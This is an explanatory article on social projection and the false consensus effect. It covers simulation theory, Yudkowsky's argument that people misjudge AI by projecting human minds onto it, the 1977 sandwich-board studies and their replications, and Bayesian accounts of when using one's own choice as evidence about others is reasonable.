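# False consensus, the curse of knowledge and the limits of predicting other people from oneself

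## Predicting other people by consulting oneself

People often work out what someone else thinks, wants or will do by asking what they themselves would think, want or do. Psychologists call this self-projection, or social projection, and have run experiments for decades on the mistakes it produces. Philosophers have argued over whether it is the basic way people understand each other's minds. In the 2000s it also appeared in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, as half of an argument about why people misjudge machines.

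Suppose a woman has arranged to meet her brother at the north door of a large railway station. She arrives late, the door is locked, he is not there and his phone is off. She imagines him arriving to find the door shut and nobody about. She thinks that in his position she would walk round to the ticket hall, so she concludes that he is there and goes to find him.

She imagined his situation, worked out her own response to it, and attributed that response to him. Each of these three steps can fail without the others. She may use the station every day while he has never seen it, so he doesn't know, as she does, that there is a ticket hall just round the corner. She may have just had lunch when he has not, and misjudge what she would do if she were hungry. Or she may get all of that right, but he is a different sort of person, who would have stayed by the door for ten minutes before trying anywhere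 else. In every case her guess errs towards her own knowledge, state or character, which is called an egocentric bias. Wundrack, Prager and colleagues (2018), in *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*, give the example of someone who values a tidy desk and wrongly assumes that colleagues do too.

Empathic prediction means predicting what another mind will do by imagining oneself in its place. Self-projection is a broader term that also covers predictions made without this imagining. For example, a man who guesses that most people like coriander because he likes it is projecting without imagining himself in anyone else's place.

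### Simulation theory and theory-theory

*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines mindreading, as philosophers use the word, as the ordinary capacity to represent other people's mental states, reason about them and respond to them. Simulation theory holds that people do this by running their own mental processes on pretend inputs. The woman at the station imagines finding a locked door and nobody there, uses her own decision-making to work out what she would do, and predicts that her brother will do the same. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, as Wundrack and colleagues summarise him, describes much the same sequence, in which a person generates a model perspective, introspects it, and only then attributes it to somebody else. According to *Simulation theory* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000), people can simulate emotions as well as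 decisions. The theory is attractive because someone who can reuse her own brain in this way doesn't need to store general information about what makes people tick. In the words of an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, "We just do the ticking for them." The same edition allows for adjustments where the other person plainly differs, for instance in skill. A strong chess player who wants to predict a beginner's move needs to do more than find her own best move.

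Theory-theory is the view that people understand other minds by applying a set of beliefs about how minds work. These beliefs are usually tacit, and people need not be able to state them. At the station, they might include the beliefs that people who find one door locked look for another, that people who expect company wait where others can see them, and that her brother hates standing about. The woman derives her prediction from these beliefs and the facts of the case, without having to imagine being him. In an early precursor of the idea, the psychologist Fritz Heider described "commonsense psychology" in 1958 as a sophisticated conceptual scheme. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, he thought it shaped people's perception of the social world about as deeply as Kant's categories shape their perception of the physical one.

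The two views part company over what a predictor needs. A simulator needs a target that works as she does: if his machinery differs from hers, she will get the wrong output however carefully she sets up the inputs. A theorist needs true beliefs about the target, and if she has them it does not matter how little she resembles it. Real people may well mix the two, since even the chess player's adjustment requires some belief about beginners. (Philosophers and psychologists dispute whether the typical mistakes people make count in favour of simulation.)

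### The claim in AI risk writing

The argument about AI depends on simulation needing a target similar to oneself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He opens the August 2006 draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky, 2006), which he explains partly by self-projection.

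*The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, a blog post that Yudkowsky published in June 2008, argues from genetics that all complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species are universal and that individuals differ in minor details. Robins may differ in how smooth their feathers are, for example, but they all have wings. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene independently of the rest, only one organism in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has all ten. Yudkowsky's example, with six genes at ten per cent each, gives one in a million. Natural selection cannot favour an adaptation while its genes are scattered like this, because almost no organism has the complete set and benefits from it. The adaptation has to evolve gene by gene, and a gene that helps only in combination with another comes under significant selection only when the other is already common.

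He applies this to the brain and concludes that all humans share the same basic mental design, a principle called the psychic unity of humankind, for which he cites the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. As support, he says that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* allows a single exception, for emotional differences between men and women where selection has pulled the sexes in opposite directions, and ends by saying that humans "must all be very nearly clones".

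One reader objected in the comments that a gene can spread even when only a fifth of the population carries the partner gene it depends on, provided it does no harm alone. Selection for it is then five times weaker, but still present. The same reader noted that other species do contain strikingly different forms. These objections damage the strict claim that complex adaptations are "necessarily" universal more than they damage the general picture. Another comment, more important for prediction, was that humans may be nearly identical compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously from the point of view of one human trying to predict another.

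Yudkowsky argues that every powerful intelligence the ancestors of today's humans met was another human. They therefore evolved to understand others by putting themselves in the others' shoes, "for that which needed to be modeled was similar to the modeler". He writes that querying one's own brain "works fine, as an adaptive instinct", so long as the thing to predict is another human.

Yudkowsky explains more of the mechanism in *Humans in Funny Suits*, a July 2008 post named after science-fiction fans' phrase for aliens who think just like people. He considers the objection that we don't assume others are just like us, since we know they have different moods and beliefs, and replies that this knowledge supplies only the inputs. A calm person can still predict an angry enemy by imposing a "shadow" of the enemy's anger and beliefs on her own brain and seeing what follows, but the prediction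 comes from machinery that she shares with the enemy and does not understand. This is simulation theory, though he doesn't call it that. The claim requires people to respond alike to a given mood, opinion and stock of knowledge, even if they differ in all three, and it requires the predictor to set those inputs correctly. Yudkowsky calls the procedure "empathic inference" and says that it "works for humans, more or less".

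Yudkowsky argues that consulting oneself does not work for predicting nonhuman minds. "We cannot query our own brains for answers about nonhuman optimization processes", he writes, where an optimization process is anything that produces complex, functional results, whether or not it has a mind. One of his examples is natural selection. Early biologists tried to predict evolution by asking what they would do in its place, and by his account they produced a great deal of nonsense that the field began to clear out only in the late 1960s. His other example is the pulp-magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. He suspects that the artist never reasoned about what an insect would desire, but saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself and so gave the monster the same response to her. He argues that the space of possible AI designs is so much larger than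 the space of human brains that there is no reason to expect the artist's method to work better for AI.

He does cite an experiment for the claim that people project onto nonhuman minds without meaning to. Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996) worked with people who firmly professed that God can be in many places at once. But when they answered questions about stories in which God acts, or retold those stories, they described a being who is in one place and does one thing at a time. Another group read the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's role, and made the same kind of mistake, though less strongly. So people's stated beliefs about how a mind differs from their own do not reliably shape their predictions about it. The experiment suits his purpose, but it bears only on the nonhuman half of his argument. He supports the human half with work on shared emotions and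 shared design, but cites no measurement of how often people who consult themselves predict others correctly.

Yudkowsky claims less reliability than "works fine" suggests at first reading. An adaptive instinct can fail often and still be worth having if the alternative is to have no idea. *Humans in Funny Suits* makes a similar comparison. Yudkowsky thinks a system as complicated as a brain but unlike one's own would take "scientific lifetimes" to unravel, and next to that, a method that was right two times in three would be remarkably good. He gives no success rate, and *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* covers only design, not how well people predict each other.

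*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a later and more guarded restatement. It says the method works "better" when the two minds are similar, without claiming that it then works well. It adds that many people in history have wrongly guessed that someone else would do as they would, and that some died as a result. It defends the practice on the grounds that a human brain has no alternative, because it cannot write itself new code to simulate another brain's neurons. An artificial mind might not have that limitation. In a post of January 2009, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that models other minds directly, as it would model any object, without putting itself in their place. That would be theory-theory with a far better theory than people have. How the human experiments affect the argument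 as a whole depends partly on which of these wordings one takes as the claim.

### Why a biased guess can be nearly right

It also depends on whether the experiments measure bias or accuracy. An egocentric bias is a tendency to err towards one's own position, while accuracy depends on how large the errors are, in either direction. Predictions can therefore be both biased and accurate.

An invented case shows the difference between bias and inaccuracy. Four people in an office would like the heating at 20, 21, 21 and 22 degrees. Ana likes 22, assumes that everybody is like her, and guesses 22 for all four. Her guesses are too high by 2, 1, 1 and 0 degrees, so she is biased towards her own preference but misses by only one degree on average. Ben likes 18, but he ignores his own preference and guesses 23, 18, 24 and 19 more or less at random. His guesses are alternately three degrees too high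 and three degrees too low. These errors cancel out, so they show no bias towards 18 or any other temperature, but his average miss is three times as large as Ana's.

If Ben had used Ana's method and guessed 18 for everyone, he would have missed by 2, 3, 3 and 4 degrees. His average error would again have been three degrees, the same as when he guessed at random, but every error would have been toward his own preference. A person who projects completely is wrong by exactly the difference between herself and the other person. Ana did well because her preference happened to be close to those of her colleagues, but since she made the same guess for everyone, she cannot tell who in the office feels the cold.

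*Mindful self-focus* (Wundrack and Specht, 2023) draws on earlier work to argue that a bias can make predictions more robust under uncertainty, and that people can be right about others for the "wrong" reason, because they consulted themselves and not the evidence about the other person. Wundrack and colleagues also note that shedding an egocentric bias does not by itself make anyone better at taking another's perspective. People also have to replace the bias with what they know about the other person, which Ben did not do.

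Wundrack and Specht observe that most tests in this area measure bias or accuracy but not both. Studies that ask people how many of their peers share their preferences typically measure bias. In their own study, which tested accuracy, 543 adults watched a fifteen-minute film about four people spending an evening together and answered 44 multiple-choice questions about what the characters thought, felt and intended. On average, about 34 answers matched the scoring key, but that score doesn't show whether the ten or so misses leaned towards the viewers' own thoughts and feelings. A bias experiment can show that people rely too much on themselves without showing whether they end up about a degree out, as Ana did.

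## The sandwich-board study and the false consensus effect

Psychologists at Stanford University asked students to walk round the campus wearing an advertising board, and then to estimate how many other students would agree to do it. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most others would choose as they had. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) named this pattern, in which people who make a choice estimate it to be more common than do people who choose otherwise. The researchers were looking for bias, but they also recorded what the students chose, so their figures allow a rough check on the accuracy of the estimates.

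### The four studies

In Study 1, Ross and colleagues had 320 undergraduates each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks you whether you like shopping there, and you praise the meat and the prices. He then reveals that a crew has filmed you, and asks you to sign a release so that the supermarket can use the film in a television commercial. The choices in the other stories were whether to write term papers alone or in groups, whether to pay a speeding fine or contest it in court, and how to vote in a referendum on money for space exploration. The students first estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves.

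Students who would sign the supermarket release estimated on average that 75.6% of their peers would sign, while those who would not sign estimated 57.3%. The same kind of gap appeared in all four stories, from about 9 points for the space referendum to about 21 for the term papers.

Study 2 dealt with habits, traits and expectations. Eighty students placed themselves in one of two categories on each of 35 items and estimated what percentage of "college students in general" belonged to each category. One item, about removing President Nixon from office, became unusable during the study. On 32 of the other 34, students in a category gave higher estimates of its size than students outside it, as predicted, but only 17 of the differences passed even a lenient test of statistical significance. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students shared their preference, while those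 who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. Some of the largest differences concerned politics. Students who expected to see a woman on the Supreme Court within ten years estimated that 63.3% of students expected it too, while those who did not expect it estimated 34.6%.

The sandwich board first appeared in Study 3, as another hypothetical story. The researchers asked 104 students to imagine that an experimenter wanted them to walk round campus for half an hour wearing a sign and counting the people who commented on it. The sign read "Eat at Joe's" for about half the students and "Repent" for the rest. Those who said they would wear it estimated that 61.4% of their peers would do the same, while those who said they would refuse put the figure at 30.4%.

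In Study 4 the request was real. Eighty students came to the laboratory in small groups, expecting an experiment on communication techniques. The experimenter showed them the board, explained the route and the tally sheet, and told them they would get their course credit even if they refused. Each student privately ticked a box to accept or decline, then estimated how many others would agree. The estimates averaged 62.2% among those who accepted and 33.0% among those who declined. This gap of 29 points was close to the 31 points found when students only imagined the request, so it did not depend on the choice being hypothetical.

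### Estimates against actual choices

In Study 4, 60% of the students agreed to wear a sign. Those who agreed guessed on average that 62.2% would, which was nearly right, while those who refused guessed 27 points too low. But the 62.2% average combines two errors in opposite directions. When the sign read "Eat at Joe's", 70% agreed, and the agreers underestimated that share at 60.8%. When it read "Repent", 50% agreed, and the agreers overestimated the share at 63.5%.

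| Choice | Students who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the supermarket release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write term papers alone | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote for a space cutback | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (imagined) | 53% | 64.6% | 31.2% |
| Wear "Repent" (imagined) | 51% | 58.3% | 29.7% |
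| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real) | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Wear "Repent" (real) | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

The students who estimated worst were mostly those who had made the less popular choice. Students in the minority missed the actual rate by 21 points on average and students in the majority by 8, leaving out the real "Repent" group, which split evenly. Every minority overestimated how many people shared its choice. The 20% who wanted to write term papers in groups thought that 54.1% of their peers did too. Three of the seven majorities underestimated their own support. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since a person in a 20% minority has far more room to guess too high than too low. Like Ana with her thermostat, people who predict others from themselves do well when they are typical, but they cannot tell whether they are typical by considering only themselves.

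These comparisons are rough. Only 40 students were asked to wear each sign in Study 4, so the rate among all Stanford students could easily have been seven or eight points away from the rate in the sample. The agreers' errors on each sign were not much larger than that, although the refusers' were. The students were also estimating for "peers", who may have differed from the volunteers. Finally, the estimates are group averages, and a group can be right on average while many of its members are badly wrong.

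By Ross and colleagues' definition, people show the effect when they think their own choice is more common than those who chose differently think it is, even if they underestimate how common it is. Ross and colleagues give the example of someone who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers. He knows that few people would join him, and may even underestimate how many would, but they claim he thinks it less unusual than the rest of us do. Similarly, abusive parents and other parents might both think the abuse of infants is rarer than it is, but the effect would still be present if the abusive parents gave the higher estimate. The agreers who faced the "Eat at Joe's" sign fit this definition, because their estimate was too low but still well above the refusers' 43.3%.

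Because the effect is defined by comparison, a researcher can also test for it without knowing the true rate. If two groups give different estimates for the same population, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison cannot show which. *Correction to Footnote 9/10*, a note from the University of Warwick, quotes Brian Mullen and colleagues as saying in 1985 that the hypothesis has "no direct bearing" on whether people overestimate or underestimate agreement with themselves. Popular accounts often miss this and describe the effect as overestimating how many people agree with you.

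### Unlike choices as signs of character

Ross and colleagues also predicted that people would read more into choices unlike their own. In their example, somebody who drinks Drambuie for breakfast will think the habit reveals little about a person, while somebody who doesn't will think it reveals a great deal. To test this in Study 4, they gave each student two invented questionnaires, supposedly filled in by one earlier participant who had agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused. The students rated each person on eight traits, including shyness, cooperativeness and cynicism, and the researchers added up how far the ratings were from average in either direction.

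Students who had refused to wear the sign drew much stronger conclusions about the supposed wearer, who was unlike them, than about the supposed refuser (scores of 139.7 and 106.8). Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about the wearer and the refuser (120.1 and 125.3), so this finding is also relative.

Ross and colleagues linked the two findings in a further analysis. When they held constant how common each student thought a choice was, the student's own choice no longer had a reliable effect on the trait ratings, except in the supermarket and term-paper stories. People seem to infer character from a choice largely because they think the choice is unusual. Misjudging how common a choice is could therefore distort predictions about individuals as well as crowds. A student who mistakes an ordinary refusal for a sign of an awkward personality will presumably expect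 that person to be awkward in other situations.

### Later tests

In 1985 Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that the pooled effect was highly significant and moderate in size. The correlation was .31, so people's own choices accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their estimates. The effect was larger when a study asked for fewer choices, and when people gave their estimates before stating their own choice.

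This finding held up when repeated with larger samples, unlike many psychological findings of that era. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings, including those from the supermarket and traffic-ticket stories. It reports each result as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. For the supermarket story, d was 1.18 among 7,205 people, compared with 0.99 in 1977. Signers estimated that 69.2% of others would sign, and refusers estimated that 43.4% would. For the traffic-ticket story, d was 0.95 among 7,827 people, compared with 0.80 in the original study.

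*Many Labs 2* drew on 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Its median effect was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Only seven of the 28 effects grew, including those for both false consensus stories. The supermarket effect was statistically significant in every sample and the traffic-ticket effect in 93% of them. Klein and colleagues found no reliable difference between Western, industrialised countries and others on either story.

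But they did not repeat the sandwich-board request. FORRT's *The "false consensus effect"*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists *Many Labs 2* as the only attempt to repeat the 1977 paper. The evidence for the most famous of the four studies therefore still comes mainly from its 80 students, although the results from the stories give good reason to believe its finding.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans to build a dataset for computer simulations of individuals. They asked each person how strongly he or she supported ten policies, such as a carbon tax and more deportations, and what percentage of the public supported each. Their analysis adjusted for some people guessing high on everything and some policies being more popular than others. Compared with people who were neutral about a policy, strong supporters put public support 16.7 points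 higher and strong opponents put it 13.1 points lower. The gap between strong supporters and strong opponents was therefore about 30 points, similar to the gap in the sandwich-board study, and it was 32 points when the same people answered again about four weeks later.

Toubia and colleagues call their outcome misperception because they subtracted actual support from each estimate. But actual support for a given policy is the same number for everybody, so subtracting it cannot change the gap between supporters' and opponents' estimates. Their result confirms, with far more people, the 1977 studies' finding that estimates vary with one's own opinion, but it does not show which side was closer to the truth.

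### Different readings of the question

The effect is easy to reproduce, but researchers disagree about its cause. Ross and colleagues suggested that people may understand the same situation differently. Each reader of the supermarket story had to imagine the man with the release form. A student who pictured somebody charming would expect to sign and expect others to sign, while a student who pictured somebody pushy would expect the opposite. Neither student need be wrong about people in general, because they are predicting what happens in two different encounters. Even in Study 4, where everyone met the same experimenter, some students may have thought mainly about the ridicule and others mainly about letting him down.

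Thomas Gilovich tested this idea in four studies, reported in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990). The effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. He then gave people either a general or a specific version of the same question, and the general version produced the larger effect. People who chose differently had also understood the options differently, and when Gilovich led people to understand the options in the same way, they tended to make the same choice.

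Some results of Study 2 fit this well. The items about everyday activities all gave exact quantities, such as watching thirty hours of television a month or playing tennis once a week, and none produced a reliable gap. The item "frequently depressed" gave no quantity, and students who put themselves in that category estimated that 55.1% of students belonged there, while those who did not estimated 39.2%. Two students can give different estimates and both be right if one takes "frequently" to mean every month and the other takes it to mean every day.

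But differing interpretations cannot fully explain the false consensus effect. The question of whether a woman would join the Supreme Court within ten years leaves little room for interpretation, yet it produced a gap of nearly 29 points.

### Friends who resemble oneself

People tend to know others of similar background, interests and opinions. If a religious person estimates how many Americans believe in God by thinking of the people she knows, she will usually guess higher than a nonreligious person would, because more of her friends are religious. Mirta Galesic, Henrik Olsson and Jörg Rieskamp call this way of estimating social sampling. If they are right, the false consensus effect may be poor evidence that people project their own views onto others, since the believer could reach her estimate without consulting her own belief.

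Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 people about ten characteristics, including smoking, belief in God and having had no money for food. People said whether each characteristic applied to them, then estimated how common it was in the United States and in their social circle, meaning the adults they had met face to face at least twice that year. The more that people with and without a characteristic differed in their estimates for their social circles, the more they differed in their national estimates, with a correlation of .89.

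Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 100 people in Germany, the United States and South Korea. People's estimates for their country correlated with the make-up of their own social circles. *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) uses this survey to test a model of social networks.

Neither survey shows that friends cause the estimates. The same people answered both questions, and a person who projects her own views onto the country could also project them onto her friends. A 2021 experiment by Luzsa and Mayr is better evidence. According to Zubrod and colleagues, participants saw news feeds that agreed with their attitudes, and high agreement combined with visible "likes" led them to overestimate public support for their own views. People with a strong interest in the topic were more sceptical. So a biased sample can produce false consensus, at least online.

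Social sampling explains the sandwich-board result less well. Few of the students had probably seen a friend asked to walk round campus wearing a sign that said "Repent", so most had no sample of such decisions to draw on. They could have imagined how their friends would respond, but that leaves unexplained how they predicted their friends' responses.

False consensus about height is also hard to explain by social sampling. Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, asked 154 students at the University of Warwick for their own height and weight, and then what percentage of students of their own sex were shorter or lighter. They offered a £5 bonus if a randomly chosen answer came within 10% of the truth. Students near the middle judged their position about right, but very tall and very short students both thought that more people resembled them than really did. Everyone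 at a university can see how tall the other students are. For social sampling to account for the result, tall students would need noticeably tall friends, which is less plausible than religious students having religious friends.

### How the wording of a question changes the effect

Galesic and colleagues also varied how they asked for an estimate, asking some people what percentage of Americans had a characteristic, some what percentage lacked it, and some for both figures, which had to add up to 100. The wording affected the results. When people were asked about others like themselves, those who had been without money for food seemed to think this was rarer than other people did. Researchers call this false uniqueness, the reverse of false consensus. When people were asked about those unlike themselves, or about both groups, the same characteristic produced false consensus.

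Their explanation is that people try to recall acquaintances of the kind the question mentions and don't manage to recall them all. Let S be the percentage of someone's circle who smoke and α the fraction of the relevant people she recalls, somewhere between 0 and 1. The three ways of asking then give three estimates of how common smoking is:

- Asked about smokers only: α × S.
- Asked about non-smokers only: 100 − α × (100 − S).
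- Asked about both: α × S as a share of α × S + α × (100 − S), which comes to S.

Suppose that 40% of a woman's circle smoke and that she recalls 80% of the people in any group she is asked about. Asked about smokers, she says 32%. Asked about non-smokers, she says 48%, which implies that 52% smoke. Asked about both, she says 40%. Now suppose that a smoker and a non-smoker have identical circles and equally good memories, and that each is asked only about people like themselves. The smoker says 32% and the non-smoker's answer implies 52%, so the smoker appears to think smoking is 20 percentage points rarer than the non-smoker does.

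Galesic and colleagues conclude that false consensus may be a less robust bias than psychologists had assumed. This is a fair warning about comparing studies that ask the question in different ways, but it barely weakens the 1977 result. Ross and colleagues asked for both percentages, and in that format α cancels out, so by this model forgetting cannot produce a gap between the two groups' estimates. The gap must come from differences in their social circles or from something else.

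### Salience, motive and conformity

People's own choice may come to mind more easily than the alternative, and they may mistake that ease for a sign that the choice is common. Psychologists have had trouble isolating this mechanism. If it were the main cause, one might expect a bigger false consensus effect when people state their own choice just before estimating how common it is, but Mullen and colleagues found a bigger effect when the estimate came first.

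Proto and Sgroi tested a different kind of salience. Very tall people or loud extremists may be so memorable that everybody overestimates how many there are. They asked students to estimate the average height of the tallest and shortest tenth of students, and put similar questions about weight, happiness and politics. Only extreme right-wing views showed any sign of this distortion, and a false consensus effect for political views remained after they accounted for it. This counts against memorable extremes as the cause, but it doesn't test whether a person's own choice is too prominent in her mind.

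People may also want to believe that others agree with them, because it is reassuring to think one's choice was normal. Students might also shade their estimates to look less odd. The wish to look normal should have more influence once people have committed to a choice, but Mullen and colleagues found no support for that prediction either. Money doesn't seem to remove the effect. It appeared at Warwick despite the £5 bonus, and the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) cites a study by Mullen in which it appeared among people who could win thousands of dollars in cash and prizes by avoiding it. Rewards discourage people from giving estimates they don't believe, but they are a weaker test of sincere wishful thinking.

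Conformity could also explain the results, with the estimate shaping the choice. A student who already expects most people to wear the sign may agree for that reason. Ross and colleagues could not rule this out, since they did not assign choices at random. They replied that students in Study 4 had a reason not to conform, because it meant either an uncomfortable walk round campus or disappointing the experimenter. The Warwick results are a better answer, because people cannot choose their height to match others.

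Even if these explanations are correct, the estimates may be partly reasonable. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, took up Robyn Dawes's argument that a person's own choice is evidence about what others would choose, so people who choose differently should give different estimates.

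## When one's own choice is good evidence about others

Ross and colleagues counted the gap between the estimates of people who agreed and people who refused as a bias. Dawes objected in 1989, and again in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), that a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population, and that even a sample that small should change their estimate of what others would choose.

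He imagines two people guessing what share of the chips in a bag are blue. One draws a blue chip and the other a red one, so the person who drew blue should now give the higher estimate. Even a single chip has to count as evidence. If the first chip drawn changed nothing, the person drawing the second would be in the same position as before the first, so that chip would change nothing either. The same would be true of every later chip, and even a sample of 100,000 would be worthless.

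If the experimenter had told a student that the previous visitor to the laboratory agreed to wear the sign, she would have been right to raise her estimate of how many students would agree a little. Dawes asks why her own choice should tell her any less, even though, from her own point of view, she is not a random draw.

Dawes also gives an example with three people and two questionnaire items. One person endorses the first item and the other two endorse the second, so the true rates are 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose they know that the rates average 1/2, but not which item is more popular. If they all guess 1/2 for both items, every guess is off by 1/6, and the average squared error is 1/36, or about 0.028.

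They can make better guesses by using their own answers. Of the three endorsements, two went to an item with a rate of 2/3 and one to an item with a rate of 1/3, so the average rate of an endorsed item is 5/9. Similarly, the average rate of a rejected item is 4/9. If they guess 5/9 for items they endorsed and 4/9 for those they rejected, the average squared error falls to 2/81, or about 0.025. The person in the minority is less accurate than before, but the combined drop in the other two people's squared errors is larger than the increase in his.

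Dawes's colleagues told him that a person's own answer predicted the group's overall rate only because the group had three people, so each answer made up a third of the total. He replied that individual answers correlate with the overall rate in a group of any size.

### How far one choice should move an estimate

How large the shift should be depends on how much a person already knows. Let p be the unknown share of students who would agree to wear the sign. A student's prior is her belief, before she considers her own choice, about which values of p are likely. A convenient prior is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a+b). Roughly, a and b are the numbers of people she has already seen agree and refuse, so a large total means that she is already fairly sure of p.

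Bayes's rule says how to update this prior:

- If she would agree, she multiplies the prior by p, the chance that a random student agrees. The result is Beta(a+1, b), with mean (a+1)/(a+b+1).
- If she would refuse, she multiplies it by 1−p. The result is Beta(a, b+1), with mean a/(a+b+1).

If two students start with the same prior and choose differently, their estimates should therefore differ by 1/(a+b+1). Under a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of p is equally likely. The student who agreed should then estimate 67% and the one who refused 33%, a gap of 33 points. Under Beta(10, 10), which puts most of its weight between 30% and 70%, they should estimate about 52% and 48%, a gap of only 5 points.

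Solving the formula for a+b gives a+b = 1/g − 1, where g is the observed gap. This value measures how much students would have had to know already for the gap to be reasonable.

| Choice in the 1977 studies | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by the others | Gap | Implied a+b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stories, average | 65.7% | 48.5% | 17 points | 4.8 |
| Wear a sign (real request) | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29 points | 2.4 |
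| Wear "Repent" (real request) | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40 points | 1.5 |

For the four stories, the students would have been reasoning as if they had already seen about five people make the choice, which seems a modest number for dilemmas about speeding fines and term papers. The gap for the real request implies a nearly flat prior, meaning that students would have had almost no idea how many people would agree. This is also defensible, since few of them can have seen anyone face such a request.

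The "Repent" gap is harder to justify because it is larger than a flat prior allows. Matching the two estimates requires a Beta prior with a of about 0.6 and b of about 0.9. A Beta distribution with both values below 1 is highest near 0 and 1, so before considering their own choice, students would have had to think it likely that almost everyone would agree or almost everyone would refuse. They might have thought so if they expected the experimenter's pressure to work on nearly everybody or nearly nobody. But the same request with the "Eat at Joe's" sign produced a gap of only 17.5 points, and it is hard to see why the wording should change the prior so much. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since the "Repent" group had only 40 students.

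None of the gaps in the table proves that anybody reasoned badly, because every gap between 0 and 100 points fits some prior and the researchers did not measure the students' priors. We can only ask which priors would have been sensible. For any prior with mean m, the warranted gap is the variance of p divided by m(1−m). The actual rates in the stories and sign requests ran from 40% to 80%. Someone who knew in advance that such dilemmas split students about this evenly should have shown a gap of roughly 8 points. The students could not have known that, but they might have guessed that researchers avoid questions on which everybody agrees.

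The same reasoning applies to beliefs about other people's beliefs. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, imagines two tourists who each choose between two unfamiliar foods. Suppose each food is equally likely to be the one that suits people like them, and each tourist has an 80% chance of preferring the one that does. A tourist who prefers food A should put the chance that the other prefers A at 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. He should also expect the other tourist to assign, on average, a 56% chance to his choosing A. Both beliefs are correlated with his choice, although neither influenced it. Vanberg concludes that economists cannot treat a correlation between beliefs and choices as evidence that the beliefs caused the choices.

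### How much students know about other students

*Perception of Social Distributions* (Nisbett and Kunda, 1985) offers some evidence about what students know about each other before they consider their own answers. The researchers asked some University of Michigan students how often they did 17 things, such as going to parties or getting drunk, and asked others for their attitudes on 21 subjects, from abortion to McDonald's hamburgers. Further groups estimated how 100 fellow students would have answered.

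The students were fairly accurate about one another's attitudes. On average, a student's estimates of the 21 mean attitudes correlated .73 with the true means, and on the ten-point questions they were off by 0.9 points. They were less accurate about behaviour, where the correlation was .42 and the average error was 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. They overestimated how often their fellow students engaged in most of the 17 behaviours, 13 of them significantly. They also showed a false consensus bias, but Nisbett and Kunda call their overall accuracy "impressive".

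To put these errors in proportion, Nisbett and Kunda drew random samples of real answers by computer and checked how large a sample had to be to be as accurate as a typical student's estimate. Three or four answers were enough for mean attitudes, and two for mean behaviours. The students were better at judging how widely people varied, and matching them took a sample of 6 for behaviours and about 11 for attitudes.

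If a student's knowledge of her peers is worth only two to four random answers (a+b between 2 and 4), her own answer deserves considerable weight as one more. The warranted gap is then 20 to 33 points, close to the gaps from 1977. The comparison is loose, partly because Nisbett and Kunda mostly measured averages on rating scales, not the percentage of people who would make a choice. Some of the students' errors also came from a general habit of overestimating rather than a lack of information, and that habit would make their estimates worse without making their own answers more informative.

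### When projecting more improves a prediction

In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) asked whether people would predict others' attitudes better if they relied less on their own. His participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. He modelled how much weight they should have given their own positions relative to what else they knew about the target.

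Overall, 65% of the business students could have predicted more accurately by giving their own positions more weight, but the result depended heavily on the target. Among those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses. Dawes notes that the students' answers were negatively related to those of the consumers, so their own attitudes were a misleading guide to what consumers thought.

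Hoch also found that people who already overestimated agreement could often have predicted others more accurately by projecting more. An invented example shows how this can happen. A man and his wife agree about seven films out of ten, but he overestimates their agreement and guesses eight. He doesn't know which films they disagree about, so he picks his two exceptions more or less at random. On average he will predict her opinion correctly for 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 6.2 films. If he had given his own opinion for all ten, he would have been right about seven. An exception only helps if there is a better than even chance that they disagree about that film. Hoch found that people had trouble identifying and consistently using information that would tell them this.

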